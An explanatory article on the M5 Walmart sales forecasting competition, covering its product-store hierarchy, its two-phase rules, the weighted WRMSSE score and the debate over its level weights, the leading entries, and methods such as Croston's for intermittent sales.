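# The M5 forecasting competition on Walmart sales and the use of product hierarchies in forecasting

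## The competition, its data and its rules

The M5 Accuracy competition was a public contest that ran from 3 March to 30 June 2020. Walmart supplied more than five years of daily sales records from ten of its American stores, and 5,507 teams forecast how many units of each product each store would sell on each of 28 further days. The data form a hierarchy, in which sales of single products add up to sales of departments, stores and states, and then to a grand total. The organisers scored the forecasts at twelve levels of this hierarchy. The contest therefore offers evidence on whether to forecast the details and add them up, forecast the totals and divide them, or do some of both.

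M5 belongs to a series of contests that the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised since the early 1980s. *The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021) reports that the first had seven participants, whom Makridakis invited by telephone or post. That contest covered 1,001 time series (sequences of measurements taken at regular intervals). M2 had only 29 series, but its forecasters could draw on inside knowledge of the companies involved. M3 had 3,003 series and M4, in 2018, had 100,000. Simple methods did about as well as complicated ones in the first three contests, but the top two methods in M4 mixed statistics with machine learning. After M5 the contests moved to finance. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a year-long contest on 100 stocks and funds.

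Most series in the earlier contests were largely unrelated. In *The M5 competition*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2022) write that M5 differed in using related, grouped series, including information beyond past sales, and focusing on products that sell only now and then. In a parallel contest, M5 Uncertainty, entrants used the same data but forecast a median and four ranges of likely sales instead of single figures, according to the University of Nicosia's *M5 competition* page.

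### The Walmart data and its twelve levels

The data cover 3,049 products over 1,969 days, from 29 January 2011 to 19 June 2016. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020), the organisers' first full account, describes how the products and stores are grouped. The products fall into three categories: Foods with 1,437, Household with 1,047 and Hobbies with 565. Of the seven departments, three are in Foods and two are in each of the other categories. Four of the stores are in California, three in Texas and three in Wisconsin.

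The smallest unit in the data is the daily sales of one product in one store. The 3,049 products and ten stores give 30,490 of these series, and every other series in M5 is a sum of some of them.

| Level | One series for each | Number of series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total (all products, all stores) | 1 |
| 2 | State | 3 |
| 3 | Store | 10 |
| 4 | Category | 3 |
| 5 | Department | 7 |
| 6 | State and category | 9 |
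| 7 | State and department | 21 |
| 8 | Store and category | 30 |
| 9 | Store and department | 70 |
| 10 | Product | 3,049 |
| 11 | Product and state | 9,147 |
| 12 | Product and store | 30,490 |
| | All levels | 42,840 |

The twelve levels group the same sales by place and by product type, and because these two groupings cross, the levels do not form a single nested hierarchy. For example, a category (level 4) includes sales from all ten stores (level 3). The level numbers are labels, with low numbers for heavily aggregated series and high numbers for detailed ones. Every sale counts exactly once at each level. A packet of cheese bought in a Texas store appears in the grand total, the Texas total, that store's total, and so on down to the series for that cheese in that store.

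Levels 1 to 9 together have only 154 series, and the three product levels have the other 42,686. The series differ in length because many products went on sale after January 2011. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues report that the shortest product-store history has 96 days and the median 1,782. Most product-store series are intermittent, meaning that they have many days without a sale and small sales at irregular intervals. In *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data*, Theodorou, Wang and colleagues (2021) sorted the series by how often sales occur and how much their size varies. About 73% had infrequent sales of fairly steady size, and they reserve the term "intermittent" for this group. Another 17%, which they call "lumpy", had infrequent sales of widely varying size.

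### Prices, events and food-assistance days

Teams also received explanatory variables, meaning information other than past sales that may help predict sales. M5 had three main kinds besides the date.

- **Prices.** For each product and store the data give an average price for each week. A missing price means that the product was not on sale that week, so a team could tell such a week apart from one in which the product was on offer and nobody bought it.
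- **Events.** The calendar marks special days in four classes: sporting (the Super Bowl), cultural (Valentine's Day), national and religious (Orthodox Easter).
- **SNAP days.** The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program is a federal benefit that low-income families receive on a debit card and spend on food. Many states spread the payments over ten days of the month. For each state and day, the data have a 1 if stores allowed SNAP purchases and a 0 if they did not.

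Forecasters know event dates in advance. In their 2021 review of contest design, Makridakis and colleagues note that forecasters generally find holidays and promotions helpful for this reason. Weather, by contrast, has to be forecast first, and in past energy contests it helped mainly over short horizons. M5 had no weather data. Theodorou and colleagues point out that other retailers may also have data on product reviews or fuel prices, and that Walmart's policy of constant low prices differs from that of chains that use discounts to increase sales.

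### The two phases

Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to solve prediction problems, hosted the contest. The organisers split the 1,969 days into three blocks and released them in stages.

| Days | Dates of the sales | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,913 | 29 January 2011 to 24 April 2016 | Open to all teams from the start |
| 1,914 to 1,941 | 25 April to 22 May 2016 | Validation: secret until 1 June 2020 |
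| 1,942 to 1,969 | 23 May to 19 June 2016 | Test: secret until the contest ended |

During the validation phase, from 3 March to 31 May 2020, a team could upload up to five sets of forecasts a day. Kaggle scored each set against the undisclosed sales for the 28 days being forecast and put the result on a public leaderboard. On 1 June the organisers released those sales figures. Teams could then retrain their models on the longer record and forecast the next 28 days. Only these new forecasts decided the prizes. Teams could still upload forecasts every day, but there was no leaderboard, so they didn't learn their scores until the end.

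The competition had two phases to imitate real forecasting, in which nobody can test several answers against the future. A leaderboard allows such trial and error, and a team that adjusts its model fifty times and keeps whatever raises its score will partly be fitting random variation in one month's sales. The organisers advised teams to use the leaderboard to check a method, not to tune it. Teams could instead tune by cross-validation, which means hiding some earlier 28-day windows from the model, forecasting them, and comparing the results with the known sales.

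Each team had to pick a single set of forecasts for the final ranking. If it picked none, Kaggle entered the set with the best validation score. Picking well was hard. Of the 672 teams that made at least one submission that beat all the organisers' benchmarks, only 415 had such a submission as their final entry.

The 28-day horizon matches the decisions that retailers usually base on such daily forecasts. The organisers required the test period to include at least two special events and to follow more than five years of data. The test days included Memorial Day, part of Ramadan and the NBA basketball finals.

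Makridakis and colleagues count 7,092 participants from 101 countries, in 5,507 teams that made 88,136 submissions. Fewer than half of the teams submitted anything once the validation sales were known. Of the 4,373 teams that entered during the validation phase, 2,939 made no submission after it. Another 1,134 teams joined for the test phase, bringing the number that submitted in that phase to 2,568.

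The test sales have been public since the contest ended, and researchers still use them. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (2026), for example, compares several newer kinds of model on M5 and three other data sets. Unlike the 2020 scores, new scores are not blind, because researchers can already see the test sales. *AME-TS* (2026), a paper on a new forecasting model, reports a slightly better score than the 2020 winner's. However, it leaves out direct comparisons with many other recent general-purpose models because M5 was part of their training data.

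### Why teams submitted only the lowest level

*M5 accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022) explains that entrants had to forecast only the 30,490 series at level 12, although the organisers scored all 42,840. Each entry contained 28 daily forecasts per series, or 853,720 numbers in total. The organisers added these up to get the forecasts for levels 1 to 11.

The reason was coherence, which means that the lower-level forecasts add up exactly to the higher-level ones. A retailer needs this because otherwise its head office might plan for 40,000 sales while its stores order stock for 36,000. Separate forecasts for each level would almost never add up this way, but calculating every higher-level forecast as a sum of level 12 forecasts guarantees that they do.

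The rule let teams start from any level of the hierarchy. In top-down forecasting, a team predicts only the grand total, say 40,000 units for a certain Saturday, and divides it among the 30,490 product-store series according to their shares of recent sales. A cheese with a 0.01% share in one store gets a forecast of 4 units. The shares add up to one, so the organisers get back 40,000 when they sum the entries. A team could also forecast each product-store series and leave the adding to the organisers (bottom-up), start from a middle level such as departments and work in both directions, or forecast every level separately and then adjust the results until they added up.

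A team could not submit a forecast of total sales that contradicted its product forecasts. Anything it knew about the total affected its score only if it built that knowledge into its forecasts for each product in each store.

A file of level 12 forecasts also does not show how a team made them. To find out whether the team divided totals, one needs its code or a description of its method. Prizewinners had to provide both, and the organisers reran the code to check that it reproduced the forecasts. However, the organisers obtained descriptions for only 17 of the top 50 entries. Mistakes about methods are easy to find even for the winning entry, which is the best documented. *AME-TS* attributes the winning score partly to "hierarchical reconciliation", which means adjusting forecasts from several levels until they agree, but the organisers' description of the winning method includes no such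 step.

### The kinds of forecasting model

The simplest forecast, called the naive forecast, repeats the last known value. Its seasonal version for daily data repeats the value from the same weekday a week earlier.

**Exponential smoothing** keeps a running average in which recent days count for more. In its basic form the forecast for the next day is

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = a\,y_t + (1-a)\,\hat{y}_t$$

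where $y_t$ is today's sales, $\hat{y}_t$ is the forecast that had been made for today, and $a$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $a = 0.1$, today's sales get a weight of 10%, yesterday's 9%, the day before's 8.1%, and so on. Fuller versions keep similar running estimates of the trend and of the weekly pattern.

**ARIMA**, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, predicts the next value from a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors. If a series drifts up or down, the method first replaces each value with its change from the previous day. Exponential smoothing and ARIMA are the standard examples of statistical time-series models.

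A **decision tree** is a machine learning model that puts a case through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the day is a Saturday and whether the price is below three dollars. It then predicts a number, typically the average sales in past cases with the same answers. The computer chooses the questions that best separate high sales from low. A single tree gives only rough predictions, so practitioners use many. A random forest averages trees grown on different random samples of the data. LightGBM, a software library that many M5 teams used, builds trees in sequence, with each new tree correcting the errors of those before it.

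**Neural networks** pass their inputs through layers of weighted sums and apply a simple non-linear function after each layer. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error on past data.

Forecasting models can also be either local or pooled. A local model is fitted to one series alone, so 30,490 series need 30,490 models. A pooled model learns from many series at once, which the M5 papers call cross-learning. Other writers call pooled models global models. If a product has been on sale for only 96 days and its data include no Christmas, a local model cannot learn how Christmas affects its sales, but a pooled model can learn this from thousands of other products. Statistical and machine learning models can both be local or pooled. Because statistical models are usually local and machine learning models are often pooled, it is easy to mistake an effect of pooling for an effect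 of machine learning, or the reverse.

### The organisers' 24 benchmarks

The organisers ran 24 standard methods as benchmarks for the teams, choosing ones that were popular, easy to obtain and needed little computation. Sixteen are statistical: the two naive forecasts, a moving average, basic exponential smoothing, six methods for intermittent series, and three versions each of fuller exponential smoothing and of ARIMA. Four are machine learning methods: a neural network and a random forest, each in a local and a pooled form. The other four are plain averages of other benchmarks.

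Eighteen of the 24 benchmark methods work bottom-up. Five forecast total sales and divide the forecast among the series according to each one's share of sales in the last 28 days of the training data, and one averages a bottom-up and a top-down forecast. ES_bu, which applies exponential smoothing to each product-store series and adds up the results, had the best overall score of the 24, and the organisers compare the competing teams against it.

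Some pairs of benchmarks differ in only one respect, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of that difference. ES_td is the top-down version of ES_bu. It uses the same procedure to choose a smoothing model but applies it to total sales. ESX is the same as ES_td except that it adds two explanatory variables, which are the number of the three states that allow SNAP purchases on a given day and whether the day has a special event.

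Comparisons between the benchmarks and the leading teams are much harder to interpret. No benchmark used prices or LightGBM. The pooled benchmarks also lacked calendar information and used only 14 days of past sales and two summary figures on how irregular each series was. When a pooled LightGBM model with prices and holidays beats ES_bu, the margin reflects the pooling, the extra information and the type of model, and the benchmarks alone are not enough to separate these effects.

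## How forecasts were scored and which levels decided the result

Each final entry received a single score, the weighted root mean squared scaled error (WRMSSE), and the lowest score won. To calculate it, the organisers measured the forecast error of each of the 42,840 series on a common scale, so that errors for the grand total and for a product that sells twice a week were comparable. They then averaged these errors, giving more weight to series with higher dollar sales.

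### The error of one series

The scaled error of one series is its RMSSE:

$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+28} e_t^2}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n} c_t^2}}$$

Here $e_t$ is the forecast error on day $t$ (actual sales minus the forecast), $c_t$ is the change in actual sales from the day before, and $n$ is the number of past days. The top of the fraction is the average squared error of the 28 daily forecasts. The bottom is the average squared daily change in past sales, which is also the average squared error of a naive forecast that repeats the previous day's sales. Makridakis and colleagues counted past days only from a series' first sale, because the zeros before a product's launch would have made the bottom too small.

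Suppose a product sold 0, 2, 0, 0 and 1 units on five past days. The daily changes are 2, −2, 0 and 1. Their squares average 2.25, and the square root of that is 1.5. If a team's forecasts have a root mean squared error of 1.2 units, the RMSSE is 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8.

An RMSSE above 1 does not necessarily mean a bad forecast, because the measure compares errors in forecasts up to four weeks ahead with errors in naive forecasts only one day ahead. The RMSSE of a good forecast also depends on the level of the hierarchy. If a product's daily sales vary randomly around a fixed average with variance $\sigma^2$, the change between two successive days has variance $2\sigma^2$. Even a team that knew the average exactly would then expect an RMSSE of about $\sqrt{\sigma^2/2\sigma^2}$, or 0.71. Total sales, by contrast, follow a strong weekly cycle that a model can learn. At that level, the naive benchmark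 scored 1.967, repeating the value from the same weekday scored 0.560, and the best teams scored below 0.2.

### Why the organisers squared the errors

Squaring the errors matters most for intermittent series. For example, a product that sells nothing on seven days out of ten, one unit on two days and three units on one day has mean sales of 0.5 units a day and median sales of 0.

| Forecast for every day | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
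|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 (the mean) | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Under absolute error, zero is the best forecast, because raising it slightly adds error on the seven days without sales and removes it on only the three days with sales. Under squared error, the best forecast is the mean, because a zero forecast's miss on the three-unit day counts nine times as much as a miss of one unit. Makridakis and colleagues chose squared error because they wanted forecasts of average sales. Zeros would also have been useless higher up the hierarchy, since a retailer that adds up zero forecasts for thousands of slow-selling products will badly underestimate the sales of its departments and stores.

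Percentage errors have a similar fault. M4 used one called sMAPE, which divides the gap between forecast and actual sales by their sum. On a day without sales, any forecast above zero, however small, gets the maximum penalty. In *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021) looked for the multiplier that would give each team's forecasts the best score. For sMAPE at level 12, the best multiplier was zero for every method.

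### How the weights work

The overall score is a weighted sum of the RMSSEs:

$$\text{WRMSSE} = \sum_{i=1}^{42{,}840} w_i \times \text{RMSSE}_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{12}\times\frac{\text{dollar sales of series } i}{\text{total dollar sales}}$$

Dollar sales are units sold times price over the 28 days before the forecast period. For the final scores, those days were the validation period.

A small example shows the effect. A shop sells $90 of one product and $10 of another, and there are two levels, the total and the products. Each level gets half the weight. The total therefore has a weight of 0.5, the first product 0.45 and the second 0.05. If their RMSSEs are 0.4, 0.9 and 1.1, the score is

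$$0.5\times0.4 + 0.45\times0.9 + 0.05\times1.1 = 0.66$$

Halving the error on the total would lower this score by 0.1, compared with less than 0.03 for halving the error on the second product.

In M5, each series is weighted by its share of dollar sales. Every sale counts once at each of the 12 levels, so each level carries one twelfth of the score. Levels 1 to 9 have only 154 series but carry three quarters of the score. The 30,490 product-store series that teams submitted forecasts for together carry 8.3%, the same as the single series for total sales. In a plain average over all 42,840 series, the 154 series in levels 1 to 9 would have carried 0.4% of the score, an influence Hewamalage and colleagues call negligible.

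The weights depend on sales in one particular month, so they do not automatically apply to other test periods. *The Nixtlaverse* (2026), a paper on a collection of open-source forecasting software, tests methods on three 28-day periods of the M5 data but reports WRMSSE only for the last.

### The final standings

YeonJun Im, an undergraduate at a South Korean university, won under the team name YJ_STU. The benchmark ES_bu scored 0.671, and the gains below are percentage reductions from that score.

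| Rank | Team | WRMSSE | Gain over ES_bu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | YJ_STU (YeonJun Im) | 0.520 | 22.4% |
| 2 | Matthias (Matthias Anderer) | 0.528 | 21.3% |
| 3 | mf (Yunho Jeon and Sihyeon Seong) | 0.536 | 20.2% |
| 4 | monsaraida (Masanori Miyahara) | 0.536 | 20.1% |
| 5 | Alan Lahoud | 0.536 | 20.1% |

No other team gained more than 20%. The team in fiftieth place scored 0.576, a gain of 14.2%. These margins are large for an M competition. Makridakis and colleagues report that the winners of M3 and M4 beat the corresponding benchmarks by less than 10%.

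Only 415 of the 5,507 teams (7.5%) beat the ES_bu benchmark, and fewer than half (2,666) beat even the naive forecast. In *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, Kolassa (2021) suggests reading the 7.5% as the rough chance that a new method will beat simple exponential smoothing, though he concedes that many teams may just have lost interest after a first attempt. The entry figures support his caution, since more than half of the teams submitted nothing in the test phase. But even if all 415 were among the 2,568 teams that did submit, only about 16% of those teams beat the benchmark.

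### Where the winner's gain came from

Within each level the weights add up to one twelfth, so the overall score is the unweighted average of the twelve level scores. This makes it possible to calculate how much each level contributed to the winner's lead over ES_bu.

| Level | ES_bu | Winner | Reduction in error | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Total | 0.426 | 0.199 | 53% | 12.6% |
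| 2 State | 0.514 | 0.310 | 40% | 11.3% |
| 3 Store | 0.580 | 0.400 | 31% | 10.0% |
| 4 Category | 0.478 | 0.277 | 42% | 11.1% |
| 5 Department | 0.557 | 0.365 | 34% | 10.6% |
| 6 State and category | 0.577 | 0.390 | 32% | 10.4% |
| 7 State and department | 0.654 | 0.474 | 28% | 10.0% |
| 8 Store and category | 0.643 | 0.480 | 25% | 9.0% |
| 9 Store and department | 0.728 | 0.573 | 21% | 8.6% |
| 10 Product | 1.012 | 0.966 | 5% | 2.5% |
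| 11 Product and state | 0.969 | 0.929 | 4% | 2.2% |
| 12 Product and store | 0.915 | 0.884 | 3% | 1.7% |
| All levels | 0.671 | 0.520 | 22% | 100% |

About 94% of the gain came from levels 1 to 9. Given their weights, these levels would have contributed 75% if the winner's lead had been the same at every level. Their share was higher because the lead averaged 0.188 at these levels, compared with 0.039 at the three product levels.

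The other leading teams also improved most at the aggregated levels. Makridakis and colleagues calculate that the top 50 beat ES_bu by an average of about 40% at level 1, 23% at levels 5 to 7, and 3% at levels 10 to 12. Scores within the top 50 also varied far more on total sales (0.162 to 0.359 at level 1) than on single products (0.875 to 0.912 at level 12). The team golubyatniks beat the winner at all three product levels but finished 48th, largely because its level 1 score was the worst of the 50.

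*Hierarchical forecasting with a top-down alignment of independent level forecasts* (2021), the runner-up's paper, observes that equal level weights make the score depend mainly on the upper levels, and describes a strategy focused on accuracy there. Averaged over levels 1 to 9, the runner-up, Matthias, scored 0.383, the best of the top 50 and slightly ahead of the winner's 0.385. On the three product levels, however, the winner did better, averaging 0.926 to Matthias's 0.965. So although the upper levels account for nearly all of the winner's lead over the benchmark, the product levels decided first place.

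A team could halve the error on total sales while barely improving its product forecasts, because errors in different products can either cancel or accumulate when the forecasts are summed. If all 30,490 forecasts are 0.1 units too high, the error is hard to see in any one product, whose sales jump between zero and two, but it adds 3,049 units to the forecast of total sales. If half are 0.1 units too high and half are 0.1 units too low, the forecast of total sales is correct.

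In *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, Ma and Fildes (2021) trained two pooled LightGBM models, one with recent sales as an input and one without. On the official test days, the model with recent sales was slightly better at level 12, scoring 0.867 against 0.872. But it was much worse on total sales, scoring 0.537 against 0.188. Overall it scored 0.660, barely better than ES_bu, while the model without recent sales scored 0.510, which would have won the competition.

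### Arguments about the weights

Makridakis and colleagues defend the dollar weights by arguing that a forecasting method is more useful to a retailer if it is accurate on the products that bring in the most revenue. In a plain average, thousands of slow sellers would outweigh those products. They add that a retailer needs good forecasts at every level of aggregation. They weighted the levels equally because, they say, M5 "does not focus on a particular decision-making problem", so they had no obvious reason to favour any one level.

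That last argument is also the main weakness of the score. Each decision a retailer bases on forecasts depends on some levels much more than others. A store deciding how much cheese to order needs the forecast for that cheese in that store, while a finance department drawing up a budget needs totals. No decision depends exactly as much on the forecast of total sales as on all 30,490 product-store forecasts together. Equal weighting also makes the score depend on which groupings the organisers chose to include. Nine of the twelve levels are highly aggregated, and a list with fewer combinations of place and product type would have given the product levels a larger share of the weight.

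Kolassa, who works for the software company SAP, considers level 12 the most relevant for restocking stores. The leading teams improved least on ES_bu at this level, and he doubts that small improvements there would save much money. Stores often have to order in packs. Of 929 products at one European retailer, only 168 came in packs of one, and the most common pack size was 12. If a store has no stock and must order in packs of eight, it will order one pack whether the forecast is four units or six.

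The organisers cited research in which small gains in accuracy led to considerable reductions in inventory. Kolassa replies that these studies do not apply to daily supermarket restocking, because one concerned a pharmaceutical company's monthly sales and another aircraft spare parts. Makridakis and colleagues themselves acknowledge the limitation that the scores have no direct link to Walmart's operating costs.

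Vermorel raises a related objection to forecasting averages at all. In his lecture on the parallel Uncertainty contest, *Number One at the SKU Level in the M5 Forecasting Competition*, he points out that an average of, say, 0.4 units is little help to a store choosing between stocking zero and one. ("SKU" here means one product in one store.) The store needs to know how likely it is to run out. Vermorel heads Lokad, which sells supply chain software and had the best level 12 result in that contest, so he has a commercial interest in the point, but it follows directly from how sparse the sales are.

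The dollar-weighted scores also don't show how the methods did on a typical series. Kolassa compared the methods' squared errors on each series. The winner beat the ES_bu benchmark on 58.5% of series, and ES_bu beat all of the top five teams on 19.3%. The runner-up beat ES_bu on only 6.7%, which Kolassa attributes to its use of whole-number forecasts. A product that sells 0.4 units a day on average had to get a forecast of 0 or 1. Yet the runner-up's weighted score at level 12 was 0.907, slightly better than ES_bu's 0.915, so its forecasts must have done relatively well on the series with high dollar sales.

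Hewamalage and colleagues suggest measuring the average absolute error in dollars instead. This measure is easier to interpret than the WRMSSE and gave more repeatable rankings in their tests. But because it uses absolute errors, it would again favour forecasts near zero on intermittent series.

The choice of level weights affects some teams much more than others. If the three product levels had made up half of the score instead of a quarter, the winner would still have come first among the published top 50, but the runner-up would have dropped to about ninth. If only level 12 had counted, the winner would have come eleventh and the runner-up 48th. Teams would have built different models for a different score, so these figures do not show who would have won under other rules.

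Researchers who use the M5 data can choose other levels. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026), a study of how to combine forecasts from several teams, uses only levels 1 to 9 because product-level sales are so sparse. This excludes more than 99% of the series, including every series that M5 teams had to forecast.

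## Sparse sales series and what happens when they are added up

In any one store, most Walmart products sell only every few days. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60% of the M5 product-store observations are zeros. A forecaster can either use a method designed for zeros or add up sales across products, stores or days until few zeros remain. Adding up sales makes weekly patterns much easier to see, but it also magnifies any error the forecasts share.

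### Measuring intermittency

Forecasters usually measure intermittency by the average inter-demand interval (ADI), which is the average number of days from one day with sales to the next, so a product that sells every fourth day has an ADI of 4. *Forecasting intermittent time series with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood* (2025) uses the common cut-off of 1.32, above which a series counts as intermittent. An ADI of 1.32 corresponds to sales on about 76% of days.

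A second measure, the squared coefficient of variation (CV²), describes how much sales vary across the days that have any. It is the variance of the non-zero sales divided by the square of their mean. If a product sells 1, 1, 2 and 4 units on its four days with sales, the mean is 2, the variance is 1.5 and the CV² is 1.5 / 4, or about 0.38. The usual cut-off is 0.49. The two measures give the four classes into which Theodorou and colleagues sorted the M5 product-store series.

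| Class | ADI | CV² | Share of M5 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Low | Low | 7% |
| Erratic | Low | High | 3% |
| Intermittent | High | Low | 73% |
| Lumpy | High | High | 17% |

Sales are intermittent when many days have none, whatever the average volume. A product that sells exactly one unit every day has low but smooth sales. One that sells 40 units every tenth day has intermittent sales, even though it averages four times as much. Erratic sales occur on most days but vary widely in size.

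If "intermittent" means any series with a high ADI, it includes the lumpy series and covers about 90% of the total. The 2025 paper counts 29,003 series, or 95%, above the same cut-off. The difference may come from the zeros before a product's launch, since the paper treats every series as 1,941 days long. *The Nixtlaverse* removes these zeros and keeps 47.6 million of the roughly 60 million daily figures. *Intermittent time series forecasting* (Damato, Rubattu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much looser definition, under which a single zero makes a series intermittent, and reports an average ADI of 6.2 days for M5. If 60% of observations are zeros, sales occur on about one day in 2.5 overall, but a minority of very slow sellers raises the average ADI across series.

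### Zeros from empty shelves

A zero can mean that nobody wanted the product or that the store had run out of it. In *Why do zeroes happen?*, Svetunkov and Sroginis (2025) distinguish naturally occurring zeros from those caused by stockouts or recording errors, and warn that confusing the two can lead a forecaster to choose the wrong method. The M5 data do not mark stockouts. Missing prices identify the weeks when a product was not offered for sale, but not the days when its shelf was empty.

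*Approximate Bayesian Inference in Linear State Space Models for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2017) gives the example of a product that was out of stock for part of its history. When the model treated those days as having no demand, its forecast dropped to zero and badly underestimated later sales. Treating the same days as missing data instead made the model's demand estimates less certain during the gap.

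The M5 data don't show how many zeros come from stockouts, but another retail data set gives some idea of the possible scale. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), the winner's report from the VN2 contest, describes weekly sales of 599 store-product pairs. About 43% of the weekly figures were zeros. About 10.6% of weeks were out of stock, always with zero sales, so stockouts accounted for roughly a quarter of the zeros. The share at Walmart could be quite different, because these figures are weekly and come from a different retailer.

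de Rezende, Egert and colleagues (2021), in *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales*, describe Lokad's entry in the Uncertainty contest. They left stockouts out of their model because they could not represent them properly with the available data, and they suggest that including them might have improved accuracy. M5 also scored forecasts against sales, not demand. A team that predicted demand perfectly would still have had an error on every day when customers wanted a product that the store had run out of.

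### Croston's method and two corrections

On intermittent series, simple exponential smoothing produces a forecast that jumps after each sale and then declines every day until the next one. A store that reorders just after a sale, when the forecast is highest, will tend to order too much.

In 1972 J. D. Croston proposed making separate forecasts of how much a product sells on a day when it sells and how many days pass between sales. *Intermittent Demand Forecasting with Renewal Processes* (2020) points out that these sizes and intervals fully determine the original series.

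1. On a day without sales, leave both estimates unchanged.
2. On a day with sales, update the estimated size: $\hat{z}_{\text{new}} = a \times \text{today's sales} + (1-a)\,\hat{z}_{\text{old}}$.
3. On the same day, update the estimated interval: $\hat{p}_{\text{new}} = a \times \text{days since the last sale} + (1-a)\,\hat{p}_{\text{old}}$.
4. Forecast $\hat{z}/\hat{p}$ units for every future day.

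Suppose a product last sold on day 0, and the current estimates are 2 units per sale and 4 days between sales. The forecast is 2 / 4 = 0.5 units a day. This example uses $a = 0.1$, as the M5 organisers did. There are no sales on day 1, so nothing changes. On day 2 the store sells 3 units. The estimated size becomes 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.1, the estimated interval becomes 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.8, and the forecast rises to 2.1 / 3.8, or 0.55. It stays at 0.55 for the next five days, which have no sales. On day 8, six days after the previous sale, the store sells 1 unit. The estimates become 1.99 units and 4.02 days, and the forecast falls to about 0.50.

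Croston's forecasts are slightly too high on average because the method divides by an estimate of the interval between sales. If the true interval is 4 days but the estimate is 3 half the time and 5 the other half, a product with sales of 2 units gets forecasts of 0.67 and 0.40, which average 0.53 instead of the correct 0.50. The Syntetos-Boylan approximation (SBA) compensates by multiplying the forecast by $1 - a/2$, which is 0.95 when $a = 0.1$. *Forecasting Intermittent Demand by Hyperbolic-Exponential Smoothing* (2013) notes that SBA is biased when demand is not intermittent. If a product sells 2 units every day, Croston's method correctly forecasts 2, but SBA forecasts 1.9.

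Croston's method also does not update its forecast when there are no sales, so if a product stops selling for good, the forecast stays at its last value indefinitely. *Intermittency and Obsolescence* (2014) mentions an inventory company that had to override the method and set its forecasts to zero after a set number of periods without demand. The Teunter-Syntetos-Babai method (TSB) solves this by replacing the interval with the probability of a sale on a given day. It updates the probability every day, counting a day with sales as 1 and a day without as 0, and multiplies the result by the estimated size.

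The table covers the invented product through day 8 and then through 30 more days without a sale. TSB starts from a probability of 0.25 so that all three methods begin with the same forecast.

| After day | Units sold that day | Simple exponential smoothing | Croston | TSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
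| 8 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 38 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

These differences had little effect on accuracy in M5. At level 12 Croston's method scored 0.926, SBA 0.919, TSB 0.928 and simple exponential smoothing 0.932. The winning team's models were only 4.5% more accurate than Croston's method at this level, compared with 77.9% for total sales.

### How errors add up

Adding series together removes zeros quickly. If a product has no sales on 60% of days in each of ten stores, and sales are independent across stores, the total will be zero on only 0.6% of days. *Reframing demand forecasting* (2021) notes that aggregation can move a product from one of the four classes to another in this way.

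The forecast errors add up too, and how fast they grow depends on what they have in common. Write the error of series $i$ on a given day as $b + u_i$, where $b$ is a bias that all the forecasts share and $u_i$ is a random part with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The error in the total of $N$ series is

$$E = Nb + \sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i$$

If the random parts are independent, their variances add, so the sum has variance $N\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{N}$. The bias of the sum grows faster, in proportion to the number of series $N$.

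If the forecast errors of the 30,490 series are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1 unit, the random error in the total has a standard deviation of about 175 units. A bias of 0.02 units in each series adds up to about 610 units in the total. This bias raises the root mean squared error of the total from 175 to 634 units, but it is almost undetectable in a single series, where it raises the error from 1 to 1.0002.

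Real errors are rarely independent. A storm can keep customers away from every shop in a state, and every forecast for that day will then be too high. If each pair of series has an error correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the total error, leaving bias aside, is

$$\text{Var}(E) = N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2$$

The second term grows with the square of $N$, so even a small correlation eventually dominates.

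| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the error in the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 175 units |
| 0.001 | 980 units |
| 0.01 | 3,054 units |
| 1 | 30,490 units |

A correlation of 0.01 between forecast errors would be very hard to notice in any two products, yet it makes the error in the total 17 times as large as it would be if the errors were independent. Subtracting a constant from the forecasts would remove a bias but not this kind of error, which can change direction from one day to the next. Correlations can also be negative. When customers who can't find one brand of cereal buy another, one forecast is too high and the other too low, and the two errors cancel more than independent errors would.

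To get ranges of likely sales for a product across several stores, the Lokad team (de Rezende and colleagues) simulated 10,000 possible futures for each product-store series and added them together, assuming the stores were independent. For levels 1 to 9, they instead fitted their model directly to the aggregated series. If errors have even a small positive correlation, adding independent simulations of all 30,490 series would give a range for total sales that is much too narrow.

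The results for Croston's method and SBA are consistent with a shared bias adding up when product forecasts are summed. SBA lowers every Croston forecast by 5%, whether or not the product sells slowly. It scored better than Croston's method at levels 10 to 12, the same at levels 8 and 9, and slightly worse at levels 1 to 7, and both scored 0.957 overall. However, the differences at levels 1 to 7 are small, and one 28-day test is not enough to show that the 5% reduction caused them.

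### Weekly patterns become visible in totals

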